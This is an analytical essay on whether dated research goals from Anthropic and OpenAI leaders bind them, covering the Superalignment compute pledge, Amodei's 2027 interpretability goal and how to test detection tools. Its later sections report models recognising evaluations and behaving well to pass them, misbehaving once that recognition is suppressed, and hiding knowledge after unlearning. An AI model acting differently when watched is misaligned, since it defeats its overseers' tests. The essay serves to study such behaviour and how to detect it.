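# Dated research goals announced by AI lab leaders, and whether they work as commitments

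## What a dated research goal is and what could make it binding

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed, by 2027, to reliably detect most problems in AI models by studying their inner workings. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI set target dates of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It repeated both dates in *Research acceleration* (2026).

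A dated research goal is a public statement that a company aims to reach a specific research result by a specific date. Many similar statements don't meet this definition. In the same essay, Amodei described a "long-run aspiration" to give models something like a brain scan, but he gave no date by which to check whether Anthropic had done it. A plan to spend a certain sum on computing by a certain year has a date, but the spending is an input to research rather than a result.

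Neither company promised to meet its dates. Whether anyone can hold the companies to those dates therefore depends on what other effects a public goal has and on how clearly each company stated its goal.

### Forecasts, promises and rules

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, no matter who makes it happen. Amodei made one when he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If that proves wrong, he misjudged the pace of the technology. If Anthropic misses its interpretability goal, people can also ask what the company did to reach it.

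Goals and predictions are easily confused. A journalist at The Information described OpenAI's targets as a "very specific prediction". In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit*, by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. But it attached March 2028 only to an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, so it would be hard to call a missed date a failure. Three months later, OpenAI again tied the date to the automated researcher itself.

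Someone who makes a promise voluntarily takes on an obligation to particular people, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008). On most accounts, those people can release the speaker from it. Anthropic made a small promise of this kind in February 2026, when it said that within six weeks of finishing an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data, it would either publish a new goal on the subject or announce that it would not. *Previous goals*, an archive on Anthropic's website, dates the report to 29 March and the decision to set no new goal to 5 May.

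A company can publish a decision whenever it likes, but nobody can guarantee that an experiment will work, so it is reasonable to state a research result as a goal. Anthropic expressed "moderate confidence" in one of its safety goals and added that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. Altman was blunter about OpenAI's targets, writing "We may totally fail at this goal" in a post quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

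A rule in a safety policy usually applies when a condition is met, rather than by a set date. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models, began in 2023 with if-then rules: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic activated a stricter set of safeguards in May 2025, mainly to prevent people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, according to its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic 2026). A rule can also include a goal. Under the third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursue, though not necessarily achieve, some of its public safety goals once its models reach a threshold for automating research.

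Anthropic distinguishes these goals from "hard commitments" and calls them "nonbinding but publicly-declared". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw little difference, because what Anthropic calls commitments do not really commit it either. He has a point, since Anthropic wrote its policy and can rewrite it.

### How a goal can bind without a promise

Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about why promises bind. *The value of a promise* (*Law and Philosophy*, 1992) sets out two traditional answers. Promises bind either because they create expectations that it would be wrong to disappoint, or because other people rely on them. A company that publishes a date creates some expectation and some reliance, even if it never uses the word "promise". A warning like Altman's makes heavy reliance less reasonable, but it does not stop people from making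 plans. A statement becomes a de facto commitment when others rely on it and hold the speaker to it, although the speaker never presented it as a promise.

Some philosophers think that even a real promise obliges the speaker only to prevent harm to people who reasonably relied on it, which in practice means warning them in time. By that standard, a company could drop a dated goal without blame if it said so early enough.

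A company's own staff often have the most reason to rely on its goals. Anthropic describes its public safety goals as a "forcing function", meaning that they should make its departments coordinate and set priorities. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the third version of the RSP, explained how this works in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views. To make its models resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's restrictions, Anthropic needed help from busy teams with different managers and different opinions about what was dangerous. Everyone knew that the company had publicly declared this aim and that its leaders supported it, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky expects a nonbinding goal to work similarly, since missing it would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and affect performance reviews. But he was describing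 one company from the inside, and his best example comes from a policy that could, on paper, have stopped Anthropic from training new models. He calls it an open question whether nonbinding goals will motivate staff as strongly.

Recruits also have a stake in these goals. Amodei stated the interpretability goal in a passage urging researchers to work on the subject, and soon afterwards he mentioned open jobs on Anthropic's team. At a conference in summer 2026, young AI PhDs queued at OpenAI's booth while, according to The Information, human internships at the company looked likely to be scarce. Its reporter asked a senior OpenAI researcher there about progress toward an automated research intern. The press returned to the goal when the date arrived, with headlines such as Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

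A dated goal can affect when lawmakers act. Amodei argued that it made no sense yet to require companies to run interpretability tests, because the practice was too immature for anyone to know what the law should require. A legislator who accepts that argument and expects the tests to work by 2027 has a reason to wait until then. If the date slips quietly, the wait will have achieved nothing. Karnofsky describes a more hopeful route, in which companies adopt a practice first, making it easier for regulators, who care a great deal about feasibility, to require it.

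Investors are the newest audience for these goals, as both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing stock market listings in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). US securities law counts statements of the "plans and objectives of management" as forward-looking. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, a company that already files regular reports with the regulator has a defence against private lawsuits over such statements if it attached meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker knew they were false or misleading. The section does not require the company to update them. It also does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so a research goal in a company's first offering document lacks this particular protection. Even there, missing an honestly stated goal does not by itself make the original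 statement untrue.

A heavy penalty for missing a dated goal would tempt a company to judge its own work generously. Karnofsky described a similar problem with the older version of Anthropic's policy, which would have forced the company to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain thresholds. He wrote that he felt enormous pressure to find that it had not. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result, but he disliked the position it was in. A penalty is therefore much more useful when someone other than the company decides whether the goal was met.

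### Five questions and six outcomes

How far a particular goal binds the company depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What would count as success? The success test is the stated condition that decides whether a company has met its goal. Anthropic set one in advance when it aimed to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks. It would write a report on whether the method's findings were more substantial than those of all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for discovering flaws. Amodei's phrase about detecting "most model problems" leaves open which problems count and how anyone would know the total.

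2. When exactly is it due? "By 2027" can mean before that year starts or before it ends, and the two readings are twelve months apart.

3. Who is the grader? The grader is whoever decides whether the company has passed the success test, and it can be the company itself or an outsider. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set its goal, defined it, measured the result and announced the grade. Anthropic also grades its own safety goals.

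4. Does the company record changes in public? Anthropic keeps a dated list of changes and an archive of earlier wordings. When an executive announces a goal in an essay or on a livestream, readers may have to find the later statements and compare them for themselves.

5. What does a miss cost? The price might be a delayed product or a bad week in the press. It might also be nothing, if nobody remembers the date.

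A company may meet its goal. Anthropic judged in October 2026 that it had done so with the jailbreak method, ahead of its target date of 1 January 2027. A company may also meet the goal under a definition supplied later, and outsiders then cannot rule out that it fitted the definition to whatever it had built. Or it may move the date. Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of a project on extreme security measures from 15 May to 30 September 2026, explaining that it wanted the staff for other security work.

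Replacing a goal is harder to spot than moving its date, because the goal can keep its name while the criterion for meeting it changes. In July 2026 Anthropic reworded a goal about the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. The company had planned to publish updates within 90 days of changing the document internally. Under the new wording, the 90 days ran from the deployment of a model trained on the changed text. Anthropic called this a clarification. In October, 18 days after the target date, it openly withdrew the wider goal and said which parts it had and had not done.

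Finally, a goal can lapse, meaning that the company stops pursuing or mentioning it and never announces that it missed or withdrew it. This outcome is the hardest to document because the only evidence may be silence, and the company may still be working on the goal privately.

### Safety goals and capability goals

Interpretability is the attempt to understand a model by examining its internal computations. Developers train a model on data instead of programming each step, so they can't simply read how it works from the billions of numbers that training produces. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that correspond to concepts or steps in reasoning. Amodei compares the tool he hopes for to an MRI scanner.

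Alignment means making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, including when nobody is monitoring them. Observing a model's behaviour is a weak test of alignment, because a deceptive model might behave well during the test. Amodei compares such a test to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round of research. Some people hope it would produce a breakthrough in alignment. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that many safety experts fear AI would instead advance beyond people's ability to control it.

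Amodei's target is a safety goal, meant to make AI easier to understand or control. The worry is that Anthropic will miss it, and how bad that would be depends on how capable the models are by then. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and Anthropic similarly ties its own list of safety goals to a forecast. It thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have achieved most of the goals by that point. If the forecast is right, a delay of a few months could matter a great deal.

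OpenAI's intern and researcher targets are capability goals, which aim at more powerful AI, so meeting them may itself be a cause for concern. On the day OpenAI declared the intern target met, it also wrote that it did not yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI". A reader troubled by that admission might be relieved if OpenAI missed its March 2028 target for an automated researcher. Holding a company to a capability date adds to the commercial pressure it is already under. The date is more useful to governments and the public as a warning of roughly how long they have to prepare.

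OpenAI would dispute such a clean division. It argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and Altman and Pachocki wrote that sufficient progress on alignment will require AI systems working alongside people. If they are right, missing the capability goal would also hold back safety work. Kahn finds a related argument of Pachocki's circular because it offers more powerful AI as the answer to the dangers of powerful AI. How much safety work would benefit depends largely on what the automated researcher works on. OpenAI has said this would include both alignment and deep learning, the technique behind today's models, but not how it would divide the effort between them.

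## OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve superintelligence alignment in four years

OpenAI planned to hand safety research to an automated researcher well before it set its current targets. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, announced a new team for this work in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", a deadline of July 2027. OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

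### The goal and the planned route

OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade, and admitted that it had no way to steer such a system. Developers at the time aligned chatbots mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This method depends on people being able to tell which answer is better. If a model writes a program too complicated for anyone to check, people may reward it for work with a hidden flaw.

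OpenAI planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview by the podcaster Daniel Filan (2023), Leike said he expected the automated researcher to first work out how to align a better version of itself, which would then do the same for the next, rather than trying to align superintelligence directly. He wanted AI to take over at least 99% of the tasks in alignment research, because people doing only the last 1% could in principle get through a hundred times as much.

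Someone would still have to make the first automated researcher trustworthy. OpenAI planned to train it using other AI systems to help people judge its work. It also planned to study how models trained on tasks that people can check would behave on tasks that people can't check. Automated tools would then search the model's behaviour and internal workings for problems. Finally, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether these methods detected them.

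Filan raised the concern that an AI system that can plan research, have original ideas and reason about how AI might deceive people already sounds dangerous, so the hardest part of the problem may come before the automated researcher can help. Leike thought only experience would settle this, but he expected to get a lot of value from a system that did small, self-contained tasks and had no long-run goals of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, remained "deeply, deeply skeptical" because he couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts easier.

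Leike also gave Filan interim dates. By mid-2025 the team wanted to have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and by mid-2026 to have mostly finished building that researcher. He said the project would take longer if models were not yet capable enough to do the research, but the problem would then also be less urgent.

OpenAI said in a footnote that the problem would not be solved until it had persuaded "the machine learning and safety community" that it was. OpenAI's own belief that it had succeeded would therefore not be enough. Leaving that judgment to outsiders is rare among goals of this kind. Leike gave Filan a good reason for it: people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, so the company would need independent assessment of whether it had succeeded. The test is still loose, because experts disagree widely about how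 hard alignment is, and OpenAI did not say how many of them it would have to convince or how anyone would find out that it had.

### The compute pledge

A research team can do everything right and still find no solution. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", so failing to solve the problem by July 2027 would not by itself show that the company broke its word. Research setbacks would not excuse breaking the compute pledge, however. OpenAI already had the chips or had ordered them, and its managers decided who could use them, so they could keep the pledge simply by choosing to.

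The pledge was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Leike explained to Filan that compute "secured to date" meant everything OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more. The distinction was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about the project using a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Rob Wiblin, head of research at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, introduced an interview with Leike that August by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources.

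One of Wiblin's listeners had noticed the difference and asked whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in more capable AI much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike thought the pledge should instead be compared with other investments in alignment, and by that measure he called it an increase of much more than threefold.

The schedule was unclear too. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a person familiar with the team's work said that OpenAI never told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. These readings lead to very different amounts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The team's entitlement would then look like this:

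| Reading of the pledge | Units due by mid-May 2024 | Units due by July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | about 17 | 80 |
| 5% each year | about 4 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, the rest in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 |

Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the project almost nothing for three years without breaking its promise. Nobody could prove a breach before July 2027, when the research is also due.

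### What happened to the team

The team began with about 20 people. Leike said in July 2023 that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The researcher Collin Burns led one of its early projects, on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones. The researchers sorted problems by whether a small model could solve them, then looked for ways to make a large model do well on the whole set, including the problems the small model got wrong. The small model stood in for future human supervisors who can't check a smarter system's work. In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

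In November Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board. According to people who spoke to Kahn, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member influential enough to argue successfully for its compute.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its share came out of the ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused. Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble getting compute grew worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while another said it had existed from the start. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

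Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other positions in the company. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of OpenAI's broader research, as Goldman (2024) noted. This arrangement could help, since safety researchers who work alongside everyone else may have more effect on the models the company releases. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took the possibility seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

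Burns and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's cofounders, had also left by late August, according to Fortune (2024). At the end of the year, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, another group concerned with the arrival of highly advanced AI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified at a trial in May 2026 that OpenAI had let members look for other jobs in the company. She left because she saw no opportunity to do the work she wanted, Piedmont Exedra reported.

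By September 2026, OpenAI described alignment as part of how it develops every model. It said it had moved safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle" and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. These changes may well make its current models safer, but Leike's team had a different task, which he described to Wiblin as solving alignment problems "that we don't really have yet". Other teams were already working on ChatGPT's safety in 2023, and OpenAI presented superalignment as an addition to their work.

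### How OpenAI answered

OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked for comment on the missing compute. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, responded publicly to Leike's resignation. They thanked him and set out a considerably different strategy, which put much more weight on testing the models OpenAI was then developing and less on theoretical work for more powerful future systems. They did not say whether the four-year goal still stood.

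Two months later, U.S. senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the compute pledge. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage of its computing resources safety research was getting instead. OpenAI answered that it was still upholding the commitment, which it said had always applied to safety efforts across the company, not only to one team. On 1 August 2024, Altman wrote in a post quoted by NDTV that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither he nor the company said how much computing it had used for safety so far.

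OpenAI's account of the pledge was partly right. The company wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". So the team's complaint that it got too little compute does not by itself prove that OpenAI broke the pledge.

However, OpenAI changed what the compute was for. In 2023 it had dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". A year later the compute was for safety in general, which could include making its current chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The same 20% target was now much easier to reach, because OpenAI was already doing a lot of that work and would have done it without any pledge.

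The people best placed to check whether OpenAI had kept its pledge had reason not to speak publicly. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity, some because they feared for their jobs and others because they feared losing shares in the company. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that he would fix it. Even so, while the terms were in force, former staff who said publicly that the company had broken its pledge might have lost that equity.

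### Where the goal stood in late 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn the four-year goal, restated it or assessed its progress, although a passing remark in an interview would be easy to miss. In September 2026 the original announcement was still on its website with the goal unchanged. OpenAI did not mention the 2023 goal when it reported that month on its automated research intern.

OpenAI's admission in the same post that it did not yet know how to reach "aligned, full RSI" safely still bears directly on the goal. Pachocki, now the chief scientist, wrote the same day that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Kahn reported. Pachocki also warned that reading the reasoning models write out as they work, one of the main ways of checking on them, was becoming less reliable. Making RSI safe is not quite the problem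 OpenAI set out to solve in 2023, but a company that could align systems much smarter than people would already have most of what it needed to do so. OpenAI was therefore in effect saying, with ten months left, that it had not solved superintelligence alignment.

The 2023 plan needed an automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving it a year to work on superintelligence. OpenAI's automated AI researcher, which would work on alignment among other things, is not due until March 2028, eight months after the plan's deadline. OpenAI's current schedule therefore implies that it will miss the 2023 goal, unless it expects to find a solution by some other route.

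Altman and Brockman have since proposed an approach to superintelligence that sets no deadline for solving alignment. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI labs to agree on limits to how smart their systems become and to require safeguards before each increase. This is a sensible response to not knowing how long the research will take. It is also an if-then rule, and it includes no account of what became of the earlier deadline.

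The four-year goal therefore looks lapsed, although OpenAI still does alignment research and the deadline has not passed. If the company did claim success by July 2027, outsiders would be somewhat better placed to judge the claim than they were in 2023. In November 2026 four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, began assessing alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. But they are examining OpenAI's models and safeguards, and nobody has asked them to judge whether the company has met its superintelligence goal.

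### Who relied on the announcement, and what OpenAI owed them

The argument for holding OpenAI to its announcement is that people made decisions because of it, as OpenAI intended. Much of the text was a recruitment appeal, and OpenAI told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" Anyone who left another job to join did so on the understanding that the team would have the means to do its work. Leike told Wiblin that the pledge showed OpenAI was "really serious about this problem", and that nobody had forced the company to make it.

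Outsiders took the announcement seriously. Wiblin told his listeners, many of whom were presumably considering what to do with their careers, that this was probably the best-resourced effort to align superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz had doubts about the plan but called the announcement "a real and meaningful commitment". Leike thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investments in alignment combined. A philanthropist who believed him might reasonably have decided that the field needed money less than before.

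There is better evidence that the announcement changed what people thought of OpenAI than that it changed what they did. The team grew from about 20 members to about 25, and many of the original members already worked on alignment at the company. Even with some turnover, the team can't have recruited very many people from outside. The effect on OpenAI's reputation was larger, and the senators' letter shows that people still remembered the pledge a year later.

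OpenAI's best defence is that nobody can promise a discovery, so the company did not owe the world a solution by July 2027. Leike never promised one. When Filan asked what would happen if the team failed, he said, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal", and added that "we are accountable to that goal". He told Wiblin that the team would need to have tried really hard and to show all its evidence, so that others could reach their own conclusions. Trying hard and reporting honestly are within a company's power, much as providing compute is, so the uncertainty of research does not excuse failing to do either.

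OpenAI owed the people who relied on its announcement at least a timely warning, and it handled even that badly. It had good reasons to reconsider the goal in May 2024, since its board had nearly collapsed, both leaders of the project were leaving, and it had come to believe in a different approach to safety. But it could have explained in a paragraph whether the goal still stood, who was now responsible for it and how much compute they would get. People who had planned around the announcement could then have changed their plans. Instead they had to piece the answer together from resignation posts and anonymous sources.

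Companies should not pledge only inputs, because compute doesn't align anything by itself. Leike told Filan that the team might need much less than its 20% and did not want to squander it. A company that cared only about meeting the figure could run wasteful experiments or count ordinary product work as safety research. An input pledge is easier to enforce than a research goal only if the company defines what counts and lets an outsider see the accounts, and OpenAI did neither.

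The pledge also affected how much people could learn from the goal. Leike told Filan that even a failure would be useful, because it would be evidence of how hard alignment is. That would have been true if a well-equipped team had worked on the problem for four years, but this one lasted ten months and, by most accounts, never received the pledged compute. If superintelligence alignment is still unsolved in July 2027, that will be very little evidence about whether OpenAI's original plan could have worked.

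## Amodei's goal that interpretability detect most model problems by 2027

OpenAI's 2023 plan depended partly on automated tools that would search a model's internal workings for problems. In April 2025 Amodei set a date for getting tools of that kind to work, writing that Anthropic had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems'" by 2027. The goal takes up half a sentence in a long essay. Amodei put the target itself in quotation marks, as if it were a named milestone, and moved directly to Anthropic's investments in interpretability startups.

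### What the goal would require

"Model problems" could cover almost any behavior a developer does not want. Amodei came closest to listing them when he described the brain scan for models he hopes for in the long run. It would look for tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. A tool might do well on one of these and badly on another. Researchers can confirm a jailbreak by trying it, but a tendency to deceive may never appear in testing.

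Whether a tool detects "most" problems depends on how auditors count them. If they know of ten kinds of problem and a tool finds six, it finds most kinds, but the four it misses might include deception. Counting individual faults could give a different answer, because common, trivial faults could outnumber rare, dangerous ones. Auditors can't count undiscovered problems, so any percentage will cover only the known ones.

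A reliable detector seldom misses a problem and seldom flags a sound model. It should also work on new models and on problems its designers didn't anticipate. Amodei gave no figures for any of these criteria. Detecting 60% of problems would count as "most", but few people would call a detector reliable if it missed the other 40%.

Meeting the goal also requires detecting the problems through interpretability. Auditors usually talk to a model and search its training data as well as examining its internal computations. When they find a problem, it can be hard to tell which method revealed it, or whether they would have found it without interpretability.

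"By 2027" is ambiguous. On 6 December 2026, Anthropic has 25 days left if it means before the year starts, and almost 13 months if it means before the year ends. A headline on the news site AiNews.com, *Anthropic CEO: We Must Understand AI Models Before 2027*, removed the ambiguity by changing "by" to "before". It also changed detecting problems to understanding models, and presented one company's goal as a duty, so anyone who remembers it will expect much more, and expect it earlier, than Amodei wrote.

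In the same essay, Amodei made a longer-term forecast. He said he would bet strongly that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. By this he meant a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced systems. The 2027 goal must be easier than this, but it's hard to say how much easier. If very advanced AI arrived as early as Amodei thought it could, a tool that reliably detected most problems in the models of 2027 might already be close to the MRI he described.

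The two dates may be compatible, because the bet was based on the current trajectory, while the goal came with a promise of more effort. Anthropic was "doubling down", and Amodei worried that the world might not have 5–10 years. On this reading, he wanted to get there by 2027 by pushing harder, but expected it to take until 2030–2035 if the field carried on as it was. Amodei could then win the bet even if Anthropic missed the goal.

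### How someone could test it

Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a particular problem. A tool detects the problem in 90% of the models that have it, but also flags 5% of the models that don't. Among 10,000 models, 100 have the problem, and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 models without the problem. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged models have the problem.

In general, if *p* is the share of models with the problem, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share depends heavily on *p* and *f*, as these variations on the example show.

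| Models with the problem | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms in 10,000 checks | False alarms in 10,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

In the original example, a clean result is more informative than an alarm. The tool clears 9,415 models, of which 10 have the problem, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 before the check. This is reassuring only if the 90% detection rate holds for the model in question, and the rate might be lower for a model that hides its problem well.

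Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on what the company is checking. A developer that audits one new model before release can follow up a few false alarms, because its investigators have days or weeks to look into each. False alarms are a much bigger problem in monitoring, where a tool checks each task that a model performs for customers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a million harmless tasks would produce 50,000 alarms.

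A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose investigators run another test, with the same accuracy, on the 585 flagged models. It would flag 81 of the 90 real problems and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the two tests together would miss 19 of the 100 problems, compared with 10 for the first test alone. If both tests tend to be wrong about the same models, the improvement would be smaller and could disappear.

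To measure these rates, researchers need models whose problems they already know. They can plant flaws, as OpenAI planned in 2023 to do, then give auditors a mixture of flawed and sound models without telling them which are which. Researchers need the sound models to calculate a false-alarm rate. A comparable group of auditors should do the same job without interpretability tools, because otherwise a success might only show that the flaws were easy to find.

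The number of models tested also matters, because a small sample leaves the detection rate uncertain. If the tools found nine of ten planted flaws, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If they found 90 of 100, the range would narrow to roughly 82–95%. Anthropic would also need to specify the kinds of problem and the pass mark before seeing any results.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by accident in training. A company could partly correct for this by keeping earlier versions of its models. Whenever someone found an accidental flaw by other means, auditors who didn't know about it could run the interpretability tools on an older version and record whether they found it. Over a year or two, these cases would form a fairer sample than any set of planted flaws.

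### What the tools have found

When Amodei wrote his essay, researchers mostly worked with features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts than single neurons do. Single neurons in a language model seemed to respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, apparently because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers found features using a technique called a sparse autoencoder. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% at best. If a problem depended on concepts they hadn't found, a search of the known features could easily miss it.

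Amodei's main evidence that such tools could detect problems was an exercise Anthropic had recently run. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several "blue teams" then tried to work out what was wrong with it. More than one succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

This was a promising start, but it measured something different from the 2027 goal. The blue teams knew that the model had a problem, so the exercise couldn't show whether they would wrongly flag a model without one. They examined only one model, and although some teams used the tools productively, that doesn't show that they needed them. Amodei said only that the exercise gave Anthropic practical experience and that the company still had to scale the methods.

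A better example came from a real audit later in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recounts that Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, identified a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that corresponded to recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern during the tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

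Interpretability here exposed a mistake that behavioural testing alone had missed, in a model that Anthropic was about to release. The tool was steering, a simple method that Nanda (2025) noted had worked better than more complex ones in his talk about the case, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. But detecting the problem still depended on behavioural tests. Lindsey's team only partly got those tests working again, so 8% may not be the true rate either.

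In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained two copies of the model they wanted to study, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. Leaving important information out of a description makes reconstruction harder, so the descriptions become more informative over time.

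Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its answers or written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such findings with other methods, and this kind of second test makes a warning more believable.

They also had AI agents use the tool to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The agents with the tool beat the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is closer to a fair test than the 2025 exercise because it compares investigations with and without the tool, although the agents were still looking for a planted flaw in a model that had one.

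The descriptions may be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, does not explicitly reward faithfulness to the model. A false sentence could in principle survive because it helps the second copy reconstruct the activation. A critic argues in *The pragmatic interpretability trap* that no one can trace which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts an auditor is trying to monitor. Auditors have time to reduce this danger with independent checks, but these would be harder to apply to every alarm from a monitor that runs all day.

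Other tools aim to show what a model is computing before it chooses its next word. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that discards many of the noisiest measurements. It recovered the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey asked readers to treat the result like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

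It might also be possible to do without the extra tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons in models with public weights to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers that other researchers had trained on labelled examples. This matters for the 2027 goal because a company with good labelled examples may get better detection without understanding the model at all, although those examples won't help it detect problems that nobody has thought of.

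Shone and Dunlap's neurons were also useful for that second kind of search. They helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had gone through extra training, and helped show how "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, worked in practice. Most of the methods the pair tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who relied on the model's answers could easily have concluded it was gone.

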